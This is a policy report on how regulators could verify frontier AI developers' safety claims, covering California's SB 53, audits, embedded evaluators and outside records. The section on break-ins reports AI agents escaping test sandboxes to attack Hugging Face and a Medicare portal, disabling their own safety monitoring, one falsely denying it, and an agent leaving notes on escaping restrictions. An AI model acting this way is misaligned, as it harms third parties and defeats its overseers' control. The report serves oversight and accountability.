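OpenAI may have changed which of its safety promises are enforceable by naming a different document as its legal framework. Nolan reported in February that SB 53 made OpenAI's existing safety commitments legally binding. After the change, OpenAI could argue that the disputed rule about safeguards was voluntary again. A court might not accept this, because OpenAI also states that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices. There is also an innocent reason for a separate document, since California and Europe have requirements that the older one wasn't written to cover.

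The new framework has four categories of risk, and OpenAI describes up to three tiers of capability in each.

| Risk | A model at the highest tier could | Status of the tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Established |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological one | Established |
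| Harmful manipulation | – | None set |
| Loss of control | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects and evade human control without reliable detection | "Exploratory", except for risks from AI that improves itself |

OpenAI worded many of its commitments loosely. It promises "appropriate" safeguards rather than specifying which ones apply to each tier. It uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and "may" consult outside experts. The process covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken promises like these. Some of the commitments are firmer. OpenAI states that it currently estimates the risk of loss of control, won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and records the results of its assessments in a report on each model.

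### The September allegation

On 14 September, the Midas Project made its second accusation, that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Since publishing the new framework, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It published a system card, a document on capabilities and safety, for each release, but none of the cards included a tier in any of the four categories.

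OpenAI had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, meaning the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. But the Midas Project points out that the framework includes no assessment of loss of control, a danger that had just become prominent because OpenAI's own agents had escaped.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI didn't explain in that reply why the tiers are missing.

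OpenAI never clearly promised to publish a tier for every model in every category, and harmful manipulation has no tiers to publish, which weakens the complaint about the tiers. The missing assessment of loss of control is more serious. OpenAI states in the framework that it estimates this risk and documents the results, and SB 53 separately requires a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model evading control. OpenAI should therefore have summarised the assessment if it made one, and seems to have departed from its framework if it didn't.

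OpenAI might answer that it covered the subject under other headings. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly less likely than its predecessor to take unauthorised or destructive actions. It also discusses a trend that could affect how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning. Under the new framework, the ability to evade such monitoring is one sign of a Tier 2 model. Readers have some of the evidence about loss of control, but not the conclusion OpenAI drew from it.

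Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million in fines. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced no finding on either accusation. At the end of September he said his team was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). His office said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

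Whoever is right, the law made this argument possible. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework directly with its system cards, whereas Wang and colleagues had to write 30 questions before they could compare companies' conduct with their pledges. OpenAI had also publicly promised to follow the framework, so it could hardly refuse to answer.

A developer's ratings are harder to dispute than its omissions. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, outside experts asked why the company still rated GPT-5.6 only "high" for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack didn't count as "critical", OpenAI needed "to say much more" about how the threshold worked. The threshold may require a more severe kind of flaw than the one the model exploited. Nobody outside the company could settle this, because OpenAI wrote the threshold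 and decides when a model has crossed it.

### Weaker promises at other developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the companies did this while publicly suggesting they were open to a pause.

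These changes could be a sign of evasion, but KQED gives no dates for them, so they may predate the law. Competition could also explain them, because a promise to pause that was easy to make when the danger seemed remote is much harder to keep when rivals are weeks behind. If a developer no longer intends to pause, deleting the promise is also more honest than keeping it, so SB 53 may be making frameworks both weaker and more truthful.

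The Future of Life Institute's grades don't show a consistent effect of regulation either. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first overall, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although both are large American developers. Mistral, the leading European company, came last despite the EU's stricter law. The grades cover safety practice in general, so a company could comply fully with SB 53 and still do badly.

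### Break-ins by the developers' own models

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. None of these break-ins clearly met California's definition of a reportable incident, so the law seems not to have required the developers to disclose them. The table gives the main dates for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
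|---|---|
| May and June | Most of the cases of agent misbehaviour that OpenAI later published take place |
| June | An OpenAI agent breaches a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face for about two and a half days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| By 22 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
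| 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic discloses four break-ins by its Claude models |
| September | The Australian government learns of the Medicare breach |
| 16 October | OpenAI has published 19 cases of misbehaving agents |

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure how well they could do it, and had confined them to a "sandbox", an isolated environment. The models escaped through an unknown flaw in the one service that could reach the internet, then went looking for the answers to their test. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the escape only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the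 preceding weeks.

Reporting deadlines can favor developers that monitor their models badly. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that finds it late can report it later than one that watches its models closely. If nobody discovers the incident, the 15 days never begin.

The Medicare breach had the longest known reporting delay among these cases. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the breach happened in June and that the government wasn't told until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The remedy depends on when OpenAI found out. If it found out in June, it kept quiet for more than two months, and the remedy is a duty to tell the victim. If it found out in September, it had failed to notice that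 its agent had entered a government health system, and a reporting duty alone would not have helped.

During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It judged their behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what the company intended, and found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

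The company published this fairly unflattering account even though no law clearly required it to. But the owners of the affected systems might have discovered the intrusions anyway, and Anthropic's first disclosure came about a week after OpenAI's. Staying silent also becomes riskier when journalists are asking whether other companies have had similar incidents. Public attention may have done more to prompt these disclosures than SB 53 did.

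One later disclosure came closer to the legal definition. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. Such deception is reportable only if it materially raises catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. OpenAI thought the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation.

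Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wanted tougher rules that went beyond reporting. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI had by then suffered most of the embarrassment such rules might cause, and the rules would also bind rivals that had disclosed less, though neither point makes the proposal a bad one.

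### Suits and subpoenas over safety statements

Government lawyers have so far relied mainly on laws that apply to any business. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) concerns ChatGPT as a consumer product. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, it claims that OpenAI launched ChatGPT deceptively, disregarded safety warnings and contributed to self-harm, addiction and mass shootings. The case isn't about safety frameworks, but it could establish how far a court will hold a developer to its public assurances.

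On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman about Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They said OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and privacy laws. They asked it to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, at least until it could show that it had them under control. They also told it to protect employees who reported wrongdoing and to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. The letter is a warning and doesn't establish that OpenAI broke any law.

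The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry that summer. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* notes that reports of an escalating federal probe into OpenAI and other developers appeared a day before California announced its own subpoena. In mid-October, the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the commission sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). The commission has announced no finding against either company.

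California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November for civil penalties and a court order. The state cites its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53, in the complaint's title. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. No court has ruled on the claims.

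A sentence in OpenAI's May framework shows why misleading statements are hard to prove. OpenAI wrote that it runs its models in sandboxes, with outgoing connections restricted by default. This was accurate for the July test, where the models had only one restricted route out and broke through it. The sentence described how OpenAI had designed the sandbox, but not whether the sandbox could hold a model that was good at hacking. Under its unfair competition law, California doesn't have to prove that OpenAI knew the sentence was misleading, but it would have to show that the public was likely to take it as a promise that the sandbox could hold such a model.

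In the other part of its case, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, OpenAI, which had volunteered a good deal of information to the public, became much less forthcoming when an official with the power to sue asked for the rest.

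### Incidents that nobody reports

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had seen fewer than a quarter of them. The figures may count different things, since a brief escape that harmed nobody could be a loss of control without being worth publishing. But OpenAI chose which cases to describe, and outsiders could not check its choice.

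Even a complete list from OpenAI would reveal little about other companies. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that other companies might have had failures they hadn't disclosed. Meta confirmed a similar incident within weeks. The Indian Express (September 2026), in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, reports that Google later did the same.

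The number of known incidents depends on how often things go wrong, how closely the developer looks and how much it is willing to publish. Suppose Northmere has 20 incidents in a year and notices and publishes all of them, while a rival has 200, notices 30 and publishes 10. The rival appears to be twice as safe, and if regulators investigate the company with the longer list, they will choose Northmere.

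The breaches that have come to light are also ones that outsiders could detect. Hugging Face noticed an intruder on its own servers, and the Midas Project found a gap between two public documents. Northmere's skipped weapons test had no outside victim. Its framework commits the company to running the test and its report lists a passing score, so someone would have to check the log, not just compare the two documents, to find the breach.

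*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report calls for more information on serious incidents and stronger verification. Its contributors include people who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports, so the criticism does not come only from hostile outsiders.

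Regulators could estimate how many incidents a developer has left off its list if they had a second source. Suppose the developer lists 80 incidents, and investigators find 10 without its help. If 8 of those 10 are on the developer's list, the list probably covers about 80% of all incidents, so the total is about 100. If only 2 are on it, the total is nearer 400. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The method underestimates the total when both sources tend to find the same incidents. That would probably happen here, because a break-in at another company is much easier for everyone to notice than a test that never took place.

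## Outside audits and records the developer does not control

If Northmere's own log is the only evidence about its weapons test, Northmere can lie about the test and edit the log to match. Once an outsider holds evidence too, the lie must also fit evidence that Northmere didn't create and can't change.

In the earlier model of concealment, Northmere could spend money to shrink a 30% risk of detection. Suppose an outside record also has a 20% chance of exposing the lie, whatever Northmere spends, and the old risk still applies if the record doesn't expose it. With *k* = 1, the expected cost of lying rises from $2.10 million to $3.88 million when the penalty is $10 million, and from $4.40 million to $24.18 million when the penalty is $100 million. Raising the penalty therefore deters lying much more when the developer doesn't control some of the evidence.

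An outside record could make admitting the missed test the better choice even in California, where Northmere did better to lie because admitting it cost $1 million and lying put only $2 million at risk. If the record had a 29% chance of exposing the lie, admitting would be slightly cheaper. All of this assumes that the outsider reports honestly, and auditors often have reasons not to.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

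Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an outside audit every year. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends the results to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the regulator. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants, mostly textile factories, in two industrial regions.

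The researchers randomly chose about half the plants and randomly assigned each an auditor. A central pool paid these auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

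Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants with ordinary audits. Ordinary auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
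| Particle readings that the colleges found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully about the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

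Pollution was also lower at the plants with reformed audits, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off the power, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants with ordinary audits, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

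### Why the ordinary audits were false

The ordinary system had respectable safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

But an auditor with a reputation for leniency got more work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements and made up the numbers. The regulator believed the reports were useless and gave them only a cursory review, so dishonest auditors were unlikely to be caught.

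The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. The accuracy bonus came later, and auditors' reported pollution readings jumped when it started, so it probably had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work best in combination. Auditors who face no re-checks could accept higher pay without reporting more accurately, and if plants still choose their auditors, being lenient still helps auditors win business. The results might also have faded after two years, for instance if the colleges had started colluding with the auditors.

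The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put its benefits at $7,300.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Because the developer hires the auditor, the arrangement looks more like Gujarat's ordinary audit system than its reformed one.

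| | Gujarat, ordinary | Gujarat, reformed | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer, but not according to the result |
| Who re-checks the work | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody is assigned to do it |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year | None |

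Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other. But a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire another auditor next year, and an auditor with only a handful of possible clients has reason not to upset any of them. Illinois doesn't limit how long an auditor may keep the same client, though even Gujarat's failed system did. Reputation might help, because AI auditors will be few and conspicuous. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their names, but point out that this incentive hasn't kept American auditing reliable without oversight.

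The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, issue reports at each release and summarize risks from internal use. It also bans materially false statements, with the same good-faith exception as in California and New York, although Levi and colleagues don't mention the ban in their summary. Illinois therefore has both a ban on false statements and an auditor to look for them. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer met it.

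The section doesn't define "substantially". If Northmere had run 39 of its 40 tests, an auditor could reasonably conclude that it had substantially complied. The auditor would have to describe the missing test and give the reason for it only if it was a "material" deviation. The section doesn't require the auditor to repeat any tests or judge whether the framework is any good.

One of the law's strengths is that it gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These precautions are sensible for weapons research, but they would make the auditor's work harder to re-check later.

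Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it redacts itself. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so the Attorney General might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit. The section sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

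OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may be confident they would pass an honest audit, or may not worry much about an auditor they can choose themselves.

Illinois could adopt parts of the reformed system while keeping its own. The state emergency agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the Act, as Levi and colleagues note. With an amendment, it could use similar fees to pay auditors whom the state assigns. A second auditor could re-check a random fifth of the findings. Assigning a new auditor every year would waste much effort in such a complicated industry, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. The regulator's cooperation would also matter. In Gujarat, the regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using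 evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

### Auditing without a settled standard

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety has few of either. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Two honest auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same developer. A developer could look for the auditor with the most lenient method, and it would be hard to prove that auditor wrong. Critics can reasonably worry that the public would trust such an audit more than it deserves.

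Auditors can answer many of the questions without a science of AI risk. For example, they can check records to see whether staff ran the weapons test on the released version, and accountants have long experience with that kind of work. Auditors also won't learn which methods work until they have done some audits, so waiting for a finished standard could take a very long time.

This reply is much weaker for judgements, such as whether a model is below a danger threshold. Gujarat's re-checks worked partly because the colleges and the auditors used the same instruments and procedures. AI auditors have no equivalent for most dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest grading audits by how much assurance they provide, from a short assessment to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Readers would then at least know how thorough the audit was. A law could also require auditors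 to certify only facts and to present their views on risk separately as opinions.

### Licensed verifiers

In Congress, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire "independent verification organizations" to audit them, and the federal government would license and oversee these auditors, according to DLA Piper. A narrower House bill drawn from the draft also proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Virginia has ordered its officials to study whether licensed verifiers would work.

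Licensing would let the government set common methods and take away a bad auditor's licence, powers that Illinois lacks. But Gujarat certified its auditors, and the threat of losing the certificate didn't keep them honest when nobody checked their readings. If developers still choose their auditors, they will have the same reasons to prefer lenient ones. The government would therefore need to re-check some of the auditors' work and pay auditors in a way that rewards deterring violations as well as finding them, as in the regulatory-market models. The White House accord's signatories are due to hire auditors by 31 December, but those auditors would not be licensed.

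A federal law could replace the Illinois audit for some developers. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the state designates that law as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits that cover incident reporting and are about as strict as Illinois's or stricter.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An annual auditor mostly examines past events, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch decisions as people make them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had started to receive access much like an employee's.

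The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

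OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026). The table compares the terms with those for an Illinois auditor.

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Auditor under Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Whatever the audit reasonably requires |
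| Who publishes | METR | The assessors | The developer |
| Can the developer block or delay publication? | It has no veto | It can request a delay | It must publish within 30 days |
| What the developer can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information | Trade secrets and information that affects security or public safety |
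| Does a law require the arrangement? | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction by Anthropic was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, which makes it harder for Anthropic to use redactions to hide bad news. METR had already made a similar statement in its pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

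METR had less access for an earlier review, which covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about models that automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that the public version left out. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report, so it updated its review to cover the changes. It promised another update if the final wording materially affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a developer could get a favourable review of one statement and then publish another.

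Reviewers who work from documents a company selects may not know what else to ask for. An embedded evaluator at Northmere could open the test schedule, see that the last weapons test came before the end of training, and ask an engineer about it over lunch. She would be much less likely to learn about a phone call or a project on a system she couldn't log in to.

Testing a model from outside reveals even less about how its developer behaves. OpenAI has supported independent tests of its models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 for deception, scheming and sabotage, dated 9 July 2026. The same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. Such an assessment doesn't show how well a developer supervises its experiments. An embedded assessor might notice weak supervision, but only if the agreed scope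 includes it. Apollo has also called for outsiders to assess training runs.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the ban on vetoes answers part of the criticism. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't send its examiners away.

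Evaluators' financial ties to developers raise a similar problem. Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. It has also taken on the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture has many other clients, but it would have an obvious reason to please such an important partner.

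Embedded evaluators are most useful at a developer that wants to find its own mistakes. A developer with something serious to hide could refuse to let them in, limit their scope or end the arrangement. Ending it would at least attract attention, especially if the evaluators were free to explain what had happened.

### Records that other companies keep

Tax authorities can check people's statements more cheaply by collecting the same information from someone else. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the authorities chose at random for a thorough audit. Employers and banks had already reported much of their income to the government. Taxpayers evaded tax on only about 0.3% of that income, but on roughly 40% of the income they alone reported. Letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported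 income but had no effect on income reported by employers and banks, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

Danes seem to have reported their wages honestly mainly because lying would have been pointless. Other companies also hold records of what AI developers do, and a regulator could collect these routinely. The table shows how these records might help with Northmere.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could contradict | What it would miss |
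|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage | The cloud provider | The date when training ended, or the total computing used | Work in Northmere's own data centres |
| Electricity use | The utility or data-centre owner | A claim that a large cluster was idle | What the computers were doing |
| Chip sales | The manufacturer or dealer | A claim about how many chips Northmere has | Chips that it rents, or buys second-hand |
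| Logs of the model's answers | Business customers | A claim that the released model hasn't changed | Models that only staff use |
| Invoices and test results | An outside testing firm | A claim that the firm tested the final version | Tests that Northmere runs itself |

Cloud records would be quite useful for exposing the problem with Northmere's declaration. Suppose its log dates the weapons test to 3 March, and the cloud provider's bill shows thousands of chips training a model until 17 March. The provider wouldn't need to read Northmere's code or data to notice this. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can use non-confidential information to tell large-scale training from ordinary use and to estimate how much computing a job consumed. But a weapons test uses too little computing to stand out on the bill, so the records could show that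 training continued after the logged test but not whether staff repeated the test later.

A regulator can also use cloud records to check whether a developer has crossed a legal threshold. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 30,000 chips just over three months and draw around 40 megawatts. If Northmere said it had stayed well below the threshold, it would have difficulty explaining bills on that scale. A developer could split the work among several providers so that none of them handled a very large job, and a regulator would then have to add up their records.

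The comparison with taxes has two weaknesses. An employer usually gains little by lying about someone else's wages, but Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three investors also sell cloud computing, and they might not want to report on a developer they have invested in. Dishonest developers could also lie about whatever nobody else records, as the companies in Ecuador did when they claimed extra costs. Outside records cover computing and dates fairly well but hardly cover the results of a developer's own tests.

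Digital fingerprints could close one of these gaps. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. An outside tester could record the fingerprint of the model it examined, and the hosting company could record the fingerprint of the model it serves to customers. If both posted them to a log that nobody can edit, anyone could check whether the two models were the same without seeing either one. Northmere's two extra weeks of training would have changed the fingerprint. A harmless step, such as compressing the model to make it cheaper to run, would also change it, so a mismatch should lead to questions rather than a fine.

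Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard machine-readable file that would accompany each AI system and describe its properties. They compare it to a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that the US government made common by requiring it from suppliers. The file would have to state how much energy the final training run used, and a regulator could compare that figure with the electricity bill. Illinois already requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to help people verify them, though such disclosures help only if someone compares them with outside records.

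### Verifying a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check training runs directly. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and the developer would keep enough information about the run to show an inspector how it had produced each snapshot. Regulators would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile unmonitored chips.

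*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops the second step. The developer commits in advance to its random settings and hands over its training data and a series of saved versions of the model. The verifier can repeat short stretches of training to check that each saved version leads to the next. It can also test whether the model has briefly memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. In experiments, these checks caught a wide range of attempted cheats, but they might still miss a small amount of undeclared data.

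The verifier can repeat a random sample of stretches instead of the whole run. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, a verifier who repeated 50 at random would find at least one false stretch more than 90% of the time. At Northmere, the verifier would discover that the last declared version wasn't the model on sale. But repeating even a small part of a very large run is expensive, and the verifier would need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

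In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways for governments to check one another's large AI projects. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warn that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it.

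All the methods for checking a training run work best when the developer has declared it. A developer that hides a whole project won't hand over its training data or saved versions of the model, and an auditor who asks for all the test logs won't get those of the hidden model. The regulator then has to look for computing that nobody has accounted for.

Suppose Northmere has 50,000 chips, and reliable records account for 97% of their running time over a year. The unexplained 3% is equivalent to 1,500 chips running all year, which could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is only a fifth of the American threshold, so Northmere couldn't have secretly trained a frontier model from scratch on those chips. But it could easily have removed an existing model's safeguards and trained it further on a dangerous subject, which needs far less computing. It could also have used chips that the regulator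 didn't know about, perhaps by renting them abroad through another company. A regulator would probably learn about such a project only if someone who worked on it talked.

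## Penalties, leniency and insiders who report

An engineer who knows about a secret project is more likely to report it if the law protects her, and perhaps even more likely if it pays her. Her employer then has more reason to confess first, provided that confessing brings a smaller penalty than getting caught. Both decisions depend on the size of the penalty, which in the American states is tiny compared with what the leading developers earn.

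### Fines worth a few minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). At that rate, it takes in California's maximum fine of $1 million in about eight minutes, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can impose for a later violation in about 23 minutes. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), an alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls California's penalties "steep", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. California's bill originally capped fines at $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the cut to $1 million among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

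The European Union's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, is much larger. Judging by the growth rates Fortune reports, Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the last quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine based on it will be about $1.5 billion.

In Becker's model, the detection probability needed to deter a developer is its gain divided by the penalty. Suppose again that Northmere, which is just above the revenue threshold, gained $2.5 million by skipping its weapons test. For a developer of Anthropic's size, skipping the test would be worth about $130 million if a new model would raise revenue by 5% and repeating the test would delay the model by two weeks. The table assumes that courts impose the maximum for both the missed test and the false statement, and that the developer loses nothing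 else.

| Law and total penalty | Detection probability needed for Northmere | Detection probability needed for the larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| California, $2 million | Over 100% | Over 100% |
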